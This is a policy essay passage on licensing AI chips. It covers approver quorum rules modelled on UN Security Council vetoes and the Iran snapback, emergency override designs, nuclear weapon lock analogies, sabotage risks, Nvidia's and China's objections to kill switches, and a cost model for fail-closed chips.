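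Russia evidently understood this. South Korea's representative said that Moscow had tied the panel's renewal to a one-year sunset clause on the whole sanctions regime, and that one permanent member had "taken hostage" the panel. With a sunset clause, the sanctions would have needed renewal every year, and Russia could have ended them with one vote. Russia was using its veto over the panel to bargain for a veto over the sanctions. Other governments had offered concessions, such as making the panel's midterm report confidential, and Russia refused them.

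The panel worked like chip firmware that needs every permanent member's consent and has no lifetime extension. A rule letting any three of the five members extend it would have saved it, since the United States, Britain and France all voted in favor. A rule requiring all five signatures would have failed even if Russia had signed, because China abstained. A permanent member's abstention doesn't block a Council resolution, but it would block an extension on a chip that needs all five signatures, because an abstaining approver sends none. Chip approvers would need a way to allow an extension without supporting it, perhaps by signing with a formal note of protest.

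The 14 years of unanimous renewals did not reveal the danger of the rule, because no permanent member had much reason to use it in that time. A chip regime could likewise renew its licenses smoothly for a decade while its members learned very little about what would happen in a real quarrel. The United Nations' *Amid Spectre of Nuclear Conflict in Korean Peninsula, Veto in Security Council* reports that speakers at a General Assembly meeting after the veto feared it would have a cascading effect on other sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, were able to replace the panel in October 2024 by setting up their own monitoring team outside the UN, but nobody could replace a missing signature that every chip required.

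The Iran case had the opposite outcome because the deal's designers had planned for a veto. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

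The answer was the "snapback", which UN News (2025) describes. If a party to the deal notifies the Council of a significant breach, the Council must vote within 30 days on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically. A veto therefore restores the sanctions, and the states that want relief need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Russia and China agreed to this in advance as part of a package they liked.

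Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner, *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The American representative said that the pre-2015 sanctions would return after 27 September unless the Council took further action, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

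The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed a veto to defeat it. If the Council had instead been voting on whether to impose the same sanctions, the nine members who opposed relief might have supplied the nine votes required, but Russia, which rejected the whole procedure, would presumably have vetoed the resolution. The sanctions would then not have been imposed, even though the members' opinions were the same.

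The parties also disagreed over whether to extend the existing arrangement. Britain had offered an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without those conditions. The vote on 26 September was again four in favor, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. An extension needed as many votes as the relief itself, so it was no easier to pass. The Europeans could hold out for their conditions because the relief would end unless the Council voted to continue it. Russia's representative called this "clumsy blackmail", and South Korea had said something similar about Russia the year before.

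Both complaints are partly true, because whoever gains from the default can wait while the others have to offer concessions. Aarne and Petrie's extension rule changes who has that advantage. Easy extensions favor the approvers who like the current rules, while hard ones favor those who can best withstand a shutdown.

The Iran case also shows that states can refuse to recognize a legal default. Russia declared on 26 September that "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called any revival of the old resolutions void, while Britain insisted that every member state had to comply. A government that rejects the snapback can keep trading with Iran and accept the diplomatic consequences, but it couldn't keep a chip running by declaring the expiry of its license void. States would therefore have more reason to fight over a chip's default than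 over a legal one before they signed.

Under resolution 2231, sanctions relief continued until somebody complained, which started a 30-day countdown. Approvers who wanted a similar snapback couldn't build it directly into a chip, because owners could keep the complaint from reaching it. Instead, each approver could run a server that signed short licenses automatically, and an approver with a complaint would announce that its server would stop in 30 days. Owners would get a month's warning, and governments would have a month to settle the matter. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chips would keep running until three of the servers had stopped. Under a rule as strict as the one for Iran, a complaint from a single permanent member would be enough to stop the chips, unless that member withdrew it.

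## Emergency overrides

If the hospital's license lapses during a dispute among the approvers, its X-ray server stops until they settle it. An emergency override would let the server run for a limited time on the authority of someone other than the normal quorum. Petrie's 2025 hardware paper includes emergency provisions for delivering licenses but gives the chip no way to run without a license.

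Like a grace period, an override gives a chip more running time after its license lapses. A grace period starts automatically, but someone must request an override, so designers can count overrides, restrict them and require an explanation afterwards.

The possible restrictions depend on the hardware. Petrie's 2024 firmware can only switch a chip on or off, so an override could be limited to particular chips, a running time and a number of uses. A three-day limit would be about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ cycles for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Restricting what the chip computes would take more than this firmware. Petrie lists a license that permits only particular model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as future work for his hardware design. An emergency license of that kind could permit the hospital's X-ray model without allowing a developer to train a new one.

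### An allowance the owner can trigger

The following design is hypothetical, because nobody appears to have published one in which the owner starts the override. After a license lapses, the owner sends the chip a command. The chip blows a fuse to record the use, and its firmware lets it run for 72 hours without a license. The owner may do this four times a year. No outsider is involved, so the override works even if all approvers and networks are unavailable.

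An emergency override also works for an owner whom the approvers have refused. Four uses in a row give 12 extra days of computing, so an owner with a seven-day license could continue for up to 19 days after a refusal. On the assumptions used earlier, the developer's 100,000 chips would do about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the extra 12 days, more than was used to train GPT-4. To stop a run by refusing renewal, approvers would have to decide 19 days before the run was due to finish, instead of seven.

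The rule for counting uses matters as much as the 72 hours:

| Rule for the 72-hour allowance | Extra days after a refusal | Work by 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One use, then the chip needs an ordinary license before the next | 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Four uses per calendar year | 12 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same, with the lapse 12 days before New Year | 24 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Twenty uses at any time in a five-year life | 60 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

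The rule in the top row is much better than the others. An honest owner can still use the allowance in several separate outages, because the normal licenses that arrive in between restore it, but a refused owner gets it only once. A stolen chip would run for three more days and then stop. The drawback is less protection in a single long outage. With daily renewal of a seven-day license, the guaranteed buffer grows from six days to nine, compared with 18 if four uses in a row were allowed.

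Counting override uses on each chip doesn't stop an owner from staggering them. The developer could divide its cluster into ten groups and trigger the override on one group after another, which would keep 10,000 chips running for 30 days. The total computation is the same as running every chip at once for three days, but staggering allows a smaller run that needs a month.

The record of each use also needs protection. Petrie points out, in a note on a related circuit, that writing to one-time memory depends on an outside high-voltage source that an attacker might disable. An owner who cut that supply could trigger the allowance repeatedly without any use being recorded. The chip should check that the fuse has changed before it starts the 72-hour period.

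A blown fuse shows that somebody used the override but not what they used it for. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on the device and exporting them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay, when developers' newest secrets are less sensitive. They estimate that describing a chip's operations takes about 10 kilobytes a second. Over 72 hours that is 2.6 gigabytes per chip, or about 21 gigabytes for the hospital and 260 terabytes for the developer. The device could also take snapshots of its memory at random moments and store a short fingerprint of each. The owner would later have to produce snapshots that match the fingerprints.

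These logs stay useful for years. An owner who disguises training as X-ray work may fool today's software, but Petrie and Aarne note that regulators can run improved software on old logs. A developer that plans to finish its model and never apply for another license can ignore the risk of later detection.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a similar rule for moving chips. A state may transfer them in an emergency for safety or security reasons if it notifies the treaty's monitoring body as soon as practicable, and that body then verifies that the transfer took place as reported. The draft covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would exclude the hospital's eight chips. It suggests placing covered clusters where inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of landing at an international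 airport. At that speed, inspectors could reach the developer's site before a 72-hour override ended, if someone told them about it.

Whether three unlicensed days are tolerable depends on how much harm a developer could do in that time. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a state could break the rules and gain a decisive advantage within hours, before others could respond. But a developer three days from finishing a dangerous model could use the allowance to finish it. Limiting the allowance to clusters of eight chips would prevent that without affecting the hospital.

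### Licenses signed in advance and sealed

Approvers could instead sign emergency licenses while they are all available and give them to a third party. This too is an illustration, though ICANN did something close to it in 2020 when it signed nine months of keys and released them a quarter at a time. Petrie's firmware licenses would suit it, because each one names a single chip and can wait in storage. The arrangement could work like this:

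1. At the start of each quarter, the normal quorum signs one 72-hour reserve license for every chip.
2. The approvers encrypt the reserves and hand them to a custodian, such as a court or a central bank, with written conditions for releasing them.
3. In an emergency, the hospital applies to the custodian, which checks the conditions and releases the reserves for those eight chips.
4. Each chip checks the signatures and the serial number as it would for any other license.

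A chip rejects any license with a lower serial number than its current one, so the reserve license needs a higher number than the quarter's regular licenses. If the 13 weekly licenses are numbered 1 to 13, the reserve is number 14 and the next quarter starts at 15. Once a chip accepts number 15, the reserve no longer works on it, even if a thief has a copy, so the reserve expires without the need for a clock. However, an owner who is refused a new license never receives number 15, so that owner's reserve stays usable until the custodian destroys it.

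This numbering can quickly use up spare fuses on existing hardware. If a hospital uses number 14 in week six, its chips jump eight numbers at once, and a chip that records each number by blowing a fuse loses eight of its few spares.

Petrie's main hardware design rules out stored licenses, so the custodian could instead hold a signing key that chips accept only for short emergency licenses. Such a key is far more dangerous than a stack of licenses, since whoever has it can issue new ones. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all, and the same precaution would suit a custodian's keys.

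Petrie and colleagues observe that a license is normally sufficient proof that somebody issued it. For a reserve, the approvers' signatures prove only that they signed at the start of the quarter, not when the custodian released it or to whom. The custodian should therefore add its own dated signature, and the chip should require both.

The main risk is that the custodian becomes a sixth approver. It has to judge whether a dispute among governments counts as an emergency, and a developer it refuses will have the legal resources to challenge the decision. The government of the country where the custodian sits could also order it to release or withhold reserves. Splitting the decryption key between custodians in two countries would reduce that risk, but both would then have to be available in an emergency. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute ordinary licenses from their existing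 servers, but he would not let them decide who gets one, because of their conflicts of interest. Those conflicts also rule them out as custodians with discretion.

Approvers would want a way to cancel the reserve of an owner they have refused. If any single approver could cancel a reserve, each would regain a veto over hospitals. If cancellation required a full quorum, a divided group would be unable to cancel any reserve, including a developer's. A reasonable compromise is to prepare reserves only for users such as hospitals and utilities, and not for clusters of 100,000 chips.

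### A key for the country where the chips are

The closest published idea to a local override comes from Aarne and Petrie, who mention devices that need a license from the government of the country where the owner is meant to use them. They intend this as the ordinary license and warn that it would give that government much more power over individual users. In an override version, the local key would work only after a lapse and only for 72-hour licenses.

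The health ministry knows the hospital is genuine, works the same hours and can send someone to check. It could also keep the server running during a foreign dispute that did not involve the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would reject a system that concentrates the power to disable chips, because it would be a single point of geopolitical leverage. A locally held key would make states more willing to join.

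Each chip needs a rule for which government's override key to accept. Manufacturers could install the key of the country of sale, and a smuggled chip would then still accept that country's overrides. Lawful resale abroad would require a signed key change. Using location checks instead would make the override depend on servers that might be down in the same outage.

Limiting the length of each emergency license is not enough, because a government could cover a whole year by signing 122 consecutive 72-hour licenses. The chip itself must also limit the number of uses, for example by requiring an ordinary license before each new emergency license. Each emergency license would prove that the government signed it, but only the government and the chips' owner would have copies. Others would learn of it when the chips next reported which licenses they had used, and a government could avoid that report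 by claiming to have lost the chips.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the regime. If a national regulator is the only approver, the local key gives it no new power. If the aim is export control, the key is safe in most countries but defeats the purpose in one whose officials are helping smugglers. Under a treaty, the other signatories want to restrain the host government, which could declare an emergency on behalf of its own leading developer. A local key might be acceptable there if chips running on it could not be combined into large clusters. A government could also abuse the key at home by giving emergency licenses to some hospitals and withholding them from a region it disliked.

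### A quorum that falls over time

The fourth design lowers the number of required signatures as a lapse goes on. Again there seems to be no published proposal, but the adjustable signing rules of Petrie and Aarne supply the parts. A schedule for five approvers might be:

| Days since the lapse | Signatures needed | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7–13 | 3 | 3 |
| 14–20 | 2 | 4 |
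| 21 or more | 1 | 5 |

Any group of approvers large enough for the current stage can restart the chips. This helps when several approvers are absent for a long time, or when one withholds a signature in the hope of being paid for it. It doesn't help when a single failure takes all five approvers offline, because none of them can sign. It also doesn't help the hospital in the first week.

Letting a single approver authorize use after a 21-day lapse also weakens deliberate refusals. If four approvers refuse the developer and the fifth is friendly, the refusal only delays the developer by three weeks. A developer that dislikes the conditions in its new license can also cause a lapse deliberately, by not loading the license, leaving its chips idle for 21 days and then running on the friendly approver's signature. Those three weeks are nearly a quarter of the length of a 13-week training run,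 a delay that a company might balk at but a government in a race might accept.

This abuse is hard to prevent while the smaller quorum can issue ordinary licenses. The smaller quorum should be able to issue only emergency licenses, with a short running time and a cap on cluster size, and the number of required signatures should probably never fall below two. Any abuse would leave good evidence, because each license carries the signatures of the approvers who agreed to it.

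The chip would have to measure time while it was stopped. With an ordinary license the owner gains from a slow clock, but here a fast clock would let the smaller quorum take effect sooner. If the chip took the time from signed messages sent by a public time service, the owner could deliver them late but could not get one dated in the future, so tampering would only lengthen the wait.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

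Designers of nuclear weapons have long had to meet two competing requirements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says that a weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never in any other circumstances. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before receiving its arming signals may not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.

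The United States used coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons that someone else might seize. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install PALs. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

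The armed forces resisted the locks but came to accept them because locked weapons could go to more bases in a crisis without leaving American control. Petrie hopes for a similar bargain with chipmakers, who might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers export controls now exclude.

British missile submarines have no such lock. Their crews can launch without a code from shore, because Britain wanted to be able to retaliate even if an attack destroyed its government. Each new prime minister writes the submarine commanders a letter of instructions, which stays sealed in a safe on board. A commander opens it only after concluding that the government is gone. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. American submarines also sailed for decades without coded locks before the Navy added coded controls.

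Unlike a sealed license, the sealed letter is only an order. The crew could physically fire without it, so the safeguard is the crew, whom the navy chooses, trains and watches. American rules, for example, require at least two certified people to be present during any authorized access to a weapon, each able to spot an incorrect act by the other. Approvers don't choose who owns AI chips, and an owner may be the party that the license is supposed to stop. A commander also has evidence that nobody on board controls, such as BBC broadcasts, and a chip's owner can't supply the chip with evidence of that kind.

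Emergency overrides for chips can be much more generous than those for nuclear weapons. Locking a hospital server does harm on the first morning, whereas a warhead can stay locked in peacetime without harming anyone. Inspectors can also often still act after 72 hours of unauthorized computing, but an unauthorized detonation cannot be undone. However, people would use chip overrides far more often, and if technicians trigger one whenever a renewal script breaks, it soon becomes routine.

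If a lock is too strict, people who fear it will fail them may quietly give themselves a permanent override. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that for years the Air Force set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The procedure for American bombers on alert was a better compromise. Crews took off with their weapons' permissive action links (PALs) already unlocked, but a separate coded switch kept them from releasing the weapons until an order came. Approvers who saw a strike or a storm coming could similarly send hospitals their reserve licenses beforehand and keep the cap on cluster size in force.

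## Sabotage, coercion and the cost of each default

Expiring licenses let approvers stop an owner who has cut every connection. But anyone who can keep the approvers from signing can also shut down every owner's chips at once. To halt a country's AI computing today, an enemy would have to bomb, hack or unplug one data center after another. If every chip needed a new signature each week, the enemy could instead attack the handful of offices and servers that issue the signatures.

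Fail-closed chips give several groups a reason to attack the approvers. A rival state that makes its own unlicensed chips would keep computing while licensed chips stopped. Criminals could demand a ransom. A government at war might want the chips off during a particular week, and could attack the approvers six days earlier so that the licenses expired in time. There is little reason to attack the approvers of plain fail-open chips, because those chips keep running without new signatures.

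Petrie's 2025 hardware design is mainly meant to stop people from running chips without permission by forging licenses, stealing keys or tampering with the circuits. He also considers attackers who want to stop chips that ought to run. They could destroy the signing keys, cut the license channel or use the security circuits against legitimate users.

### Destroying the signing keys

If an attacker destroys every copy of the private keys, the chips stop for good. The manufacturer hardwires the matching public keys into the circuit, so existing chips would reject signatures made with new private keys. Owners would have to wait for new chips, and Petrie notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to displace what is already in use. He prefers hardwiring to writing the public keys in after manufacture, when someone could set them wrongly by accident or on purpose.

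Besides distributed backups, he recommends strict physical security at every site and certified hardware security modules, like those that hold the internet's root key. A quorum also helps, because under a 3-of-5 rule an attacker has to eliminate three approvers' keys to block approval.

Suppose an attacker strikes every storage site at once and has a 30% chance of destroying each copy. If each approver has one copy, the chance of losing at least three of the five keys is about 16%. With three copies each, it falls to about 0.02%. If the rule requires all five signatures, losing one approver's key is enough to block approval, and the chance of that is 83% with one copy each and 13% with three.

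These figures assume that each copy survives or fails independently. If all the copies are stored in the same model of security module, one malicious update could erase them all, just as SoftBank's two switching centers failed together because they ran the same software. The modules normally erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker with only a drill could do as much damage as a skilled thief.

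More backups also give thieves more copies to steal. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given copy, keeping three copies of each key instead of one raises the chance of collecting three approvers' keys from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. Encrypting the backups reduces that risk, but approvers can lose the decryption key too.

Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips as a protection against theft. Separate keys would also limit the damage if keys were destroyed, since losing one of ten would stop only a tenth of the chips. This works only if approvers store the keys for each batch separately, because ten keys kept in the same five vaults could all be destroyed together.

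### Cutting the license channel

An attacker can block nonces and licenses in transit without compromising the keys. Petrie proposes satellite links, couriers and licenses that last for days, which would protect well against a storm or a broken cable. With a six-day buffer, an attacker who wants to stop the chips for three days has to block the channel for nine, which is probably beyond most criminals.

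A capable attacker could shorten that time by restarting the chips. A restart wipes the allowance in the hardware design, so malware that only reboots servers would erase a six-day buffer in minutes. If the license channel is down at the same time, the chips stay off until it comes back. The hospital and the developer in the earlier examples would both lose service on the first day. Petrie's 2024 firmware design is better protected, because a chip that restarts can load its next stored license.

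Flooding the approvers' servers with requests may also be easier than it looks. The main security blocks can't sign their nonces, so an approver can't tell whether a nonce came from a chip or from an attacker's laptop. Approvers could require each request to carry the owner's login or a signature from some other part of the chip. That would filter out fake requests, but an attacker could then lock out a particular owner by stealing or disabling its login.

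All the licenses also pass through the same small part of the chip. Petrie suggests that a microcontroller, a simple processor like those already on Nvidia's chips, could collect the nonces and deliver the licenses to the blocks. He sets lower security requirements for it because the blocks' security doesn't depend on anything outside them. That is sound for preventing unauthorized use, since a corrupted microcontroller can't forge a license. But it can discard every genuine one, and the thousands of blocks that make the chip very hard to unlock wouldn't help keep it running.

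### Turning the locks against their owners

Petrie requires that nobody be able to exploit the blocks to stop legitimate use, leak data or alter results. The main danger is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. For example, a compromised block might halt when it processes a certain pattern in the data, which an attacker could hide in a document that thousands of AI models will read. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

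Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors test one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones. For a batch of 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct a bad batch to a chosen victim. Anyone trying to disable a whole industry would need to sabotage so many chips that inspectors would almost certainly test some of them.

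Sampling works much less well if the flaw is in the approved design, because every chip then matches that design. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that rival governments develop or review the design together, with a stated reason for each choice. They think reviewers could check existing software and chip logic, but the tamper-resistant enclosure may need a new, jointly made design because its security is harder to prove.

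One proposal for states that trust each other too little to share a design is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock down whenever the two disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules. But either bloc could stop every device in the world by building a processor that disagreed on command. A third processor and a majority vote would fix this if both blocs trusted a third bloc not to take sides.

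Defenses against tampering can also be used for sabotage. Petrie suggests circuits that detect voltage glitches, a common way of making a chip skip a security check, and reset the usage allowance when they find one. Someone who only wants the chip to stop could cause a glitch deliberately, for instance by interfering with a data center's power supply. Designers could make the detectors less sensitive, but that would also make them easier to evade.

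### Refusal as economic pressure

A state that controls the signatures can refuse to renew licenses until it gets what it wants, without attacking anything. The earlier discussion of hostage-taking concerned approvers who all depend on the same rules, but this state may lose almost nothing by refusing, because the chips that stop belong to somebody else.

The United States already sets conditions when it approves exports of new chips. In November 2025, it cleared up to 35,000 advanced chips each for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The following month, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee to the U.S. government (Fox Business, *Trump administration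 greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*). In November 2026, new restrictions led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, Tom's Hardware reports.

Export decisions affect future deliveries, so a data center in Malaysia that received its chips last year can keep using them whatever Washington decides about the next order. If the chips needed weekly licenses, a decision could also affect installed chips, and their owners would have about a week to respond. A government could also collect a fee like the one on the H200 at every renewal, instead of once at the border.

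A threat to withhold approval can work even if no chip stops. A ministry that knows its hospitals' chips need a foreign signature to keep running may give way in a trade dispute before anyone mentions the chips. Outsiders could not tell how much this dependence had influenced the decision.

One of several protections Aarne and Petrie propose is a rule that a license from any one major state is enough to run a chip. This rule would suit a treaty against dangerous AI development, but it would defeat export controls, because China could license the chips that the United States wants to keep from Chinese companies.

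They also describe region locks, which would shut down a chip if it couldn't confirm that it was close to an authorized landmark server. The chip would use the same kind of timing check as the location proposals. Whoever owned the servers could decide where chips ran but could not single out one user in an authorized place. That protects an unpopular newspaper or a small company better than it protects a country, since the owner could still shut down a whole region's chips by switching off its landmark. An enemy could do the same by cutting the landmark's cable.

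The other suggestion is that governments promise to use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write limits into national laws or even constitutions. Such limits would mainly help a government's own citizens. A hospital abroad would have little chance of enforcing them, particularly in a crisis.

Countries with chip industries can resist this pressure better than countries without them. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing them without the locks. Buyers can also apply pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or let companies buy American chips only if they also buy Chinese ones. A seller who threatens such a customer may lose the market before the threat has any effect.

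### Objections from Nvidia and China

Both Nvidia and the Chinese government objected to remote shutdown in the summer of 2025, before anyone had built it into an AI chip. Earlier that year, Representative Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing chips from booting without a proper export license. The draft Chip Security Act was more cautious. According to CSIS, it avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. A fail-closed chip would fit badly with that prohibition, because an approver outage would disable it without any process.

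On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. It asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature.

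Nvidia answered the next day that its products have no backdoors allowing remote access or control, as Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, reports. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published a longer reply, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) covered on 6 August. His post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and rejects them whoever holds the controls. It argues from several directions:

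- **Single points of failure.** Good security uses many layers, so that no one weakness can shut down a system. A kill switch puts such a weakness in deliberately.
- **Precedent.** In 1993 the U.S. government introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted communications but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the existence of the backdoor damaged users' confidence.
- **Consent.** Features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are optional and under the user's control. Reber compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.
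- **Dependence.** Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars.

The point about single failures is the strongest. Petrie's design spreads the lock over thousands of blocks, but a few keyholders still have the authority to open it, and the attacks above exploit this. Requiring a quorum makes the lock harder to open with stolen keys, but attackers can still block it by preventing enough keyholders from approving.

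The Clipper Chip is a weaker comparison. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This is better evidence that determined owners get around built-in controls than that hostile outsiders take them over. Designers of licensed chips should worry about both, but only the second risk affects what a chip should do when its license lapses.

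Reber's objections to secrecy and lack of consent apply mainly to hidden switches. A licensing law would be public, and a buyer would know about the expiry date before paying. The owner still couldn't turn off the expiry, so the parking-brake comparison partly holds. As for the CT scanners, the published proposals concern data center chips, and the draft that CSIS reviewed left out consumer hardware and small devices outside data centers. But a hospital that sends its scans to an AI server would still be exposed.

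Nvidia had a commercial reason to make the argument so firmly, since it was trying to return to the Chinese market. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged local firms to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Suspicion of a remote switch may therefore already have cost Nvidia sales, although Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

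China's position later softened a little. In January 2026 it let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a month later an American official told Congress Nvidia had not yet sold any in China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which carries a Reuters explainer, puts Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers near zero as of August.

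Nvidia has moved further, but only on location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, pointed out that the company had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on its H100 chips. Foster later described private assurances that went further, but he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff never put them in writing, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia required some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. In the same announcement, which Reuters called a notable shift, the company signaled openness to limits on exports to American adversaries.

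A compulsory tool is quite different from the optional software that Reber defended a year earlier, but it reports where chips are without shutting them down. Nvidia does not appear to have withdrawn its objection to kill switches.

### What a stoppage would cost

Comparing the defaults requires a rough estimate of how much people would lose if licensed chips stopped. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $130 million a day. That figure covers only one company, and its customers presumably get more value from the service than they pay for it. But some work would only be delayed, as when a programmer whose AI assistant is down on Tuesday finishes the job on Friday.

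For all the services that depend on licensed chips, $1 billion a day is a convenient round figure, equal to about eight companies of Anthropic's size in May. It is not unreasonably high by comparison with the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that outage's direct losses at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies alone.

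The following model is illustrative, and nobody has measured its inputs. Compare a fail-closed chip with a plain fail-open one. Fail-closed chips cause stoppages, which cost

(stoppages per year) × (days per stoppage) × (cost per day)

They also reduce the chance that someone does great harm with unlicensed computing. That reduction is worth

(cut in the yearly chance of the harm) × (cost of the harm)

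If fail-closed caused one stoppage every 20 years, lasting three days after the buffer had run out, at $1 billion a day, it would cost an average of $150 million a year ($3 billion ÷ 20). If the harm it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion, fail-closed is worth that cost when it cuts the yearly chance of the harm by more than 0.015 percentage points ($150 million ÷ $1 trillion), or about one in 6,700.

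Whether fail-closed chips are worth their cost depends on how likely the harm is without them. If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar harm from unlicensed use is 1 in 1,000, the chips have to reduce that risk by about a seventh to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, their cost would exceed their expected benefit even if they eliminated the risk.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

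| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of stoppages | Cut in yearly risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 0.015 |
| A stoppage every 5 years | $600 million | 0.06 |
| Each stoppage lasts 30 days | $1.5 billion | 0.15 |
| Cost of $130 million a day | $20 million | 0.002 |
| Cost of $10 billion a day | $1.5 billion | 0.15 |
| Harm of $100 billion | $150 million | 0.15 |
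| Harm of $10 trillion | $150 million | 0.0015 |

Changing any single input leaves the required cut at or below 0.15 percentage points, but changing several together can raise it far more. If a 30-day stoppage happens every five years and costs $10 billion a day, the average cost is $60 billion a year. If the harm is $100 billion, fail-closed would have to cut its yearly chance by 60 percentage points to break even, which is implausible. People who disagree about the right default may be assuming different inputs.

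The size of the cut is the hardest input to estimate. It should include only harm that happens because a chip keeps running without a license. A developer with a valid license can still build something dangerous, and a smuggler can still use older chips that have no lock.

An estimate of what licenses prevent should also leave out any harm that governments could prevent more cheaply. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. An enemy could not trigger such a shutdown by cutting a cable, as it could with fail-closed chips. But the order works only if the company obeys, and the maximum fine of $20 million a day is less than a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue in May. Licenses would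 add most where the owner is hidden or would defy an order.

The base case also leaves out the permanent loss of the keys. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, and replacing the chips takes a year at a cost of $1 billion a day, this adds an average of $365 million a year, more than twice the cost of all the ordinary stoppages. A few good backups of the keys may therefore be worth more than a faster satellite link.

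Another option is a fallback that lets small clusters and ordinary services run after a lapse. If it avoids 90% of the cost of a stoppage but gives up 20% of the reduction in risk, it saves $135 million a year on the base assumptions. That is more than the lost protection is worth as long as a full halt would cut the yearly risk by less than about 0.07 percentage points. The danger has to be several times larger for a full halt to beat this fallback than for fail-closed to beat fail-open.

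### Why the model understates sabotage

In the model, stoppages are accidents that occur at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for jammed safes and expired certificates, whose frequency doesn't depend on the value of the system, but attacks become more frequent as the payoff grows.

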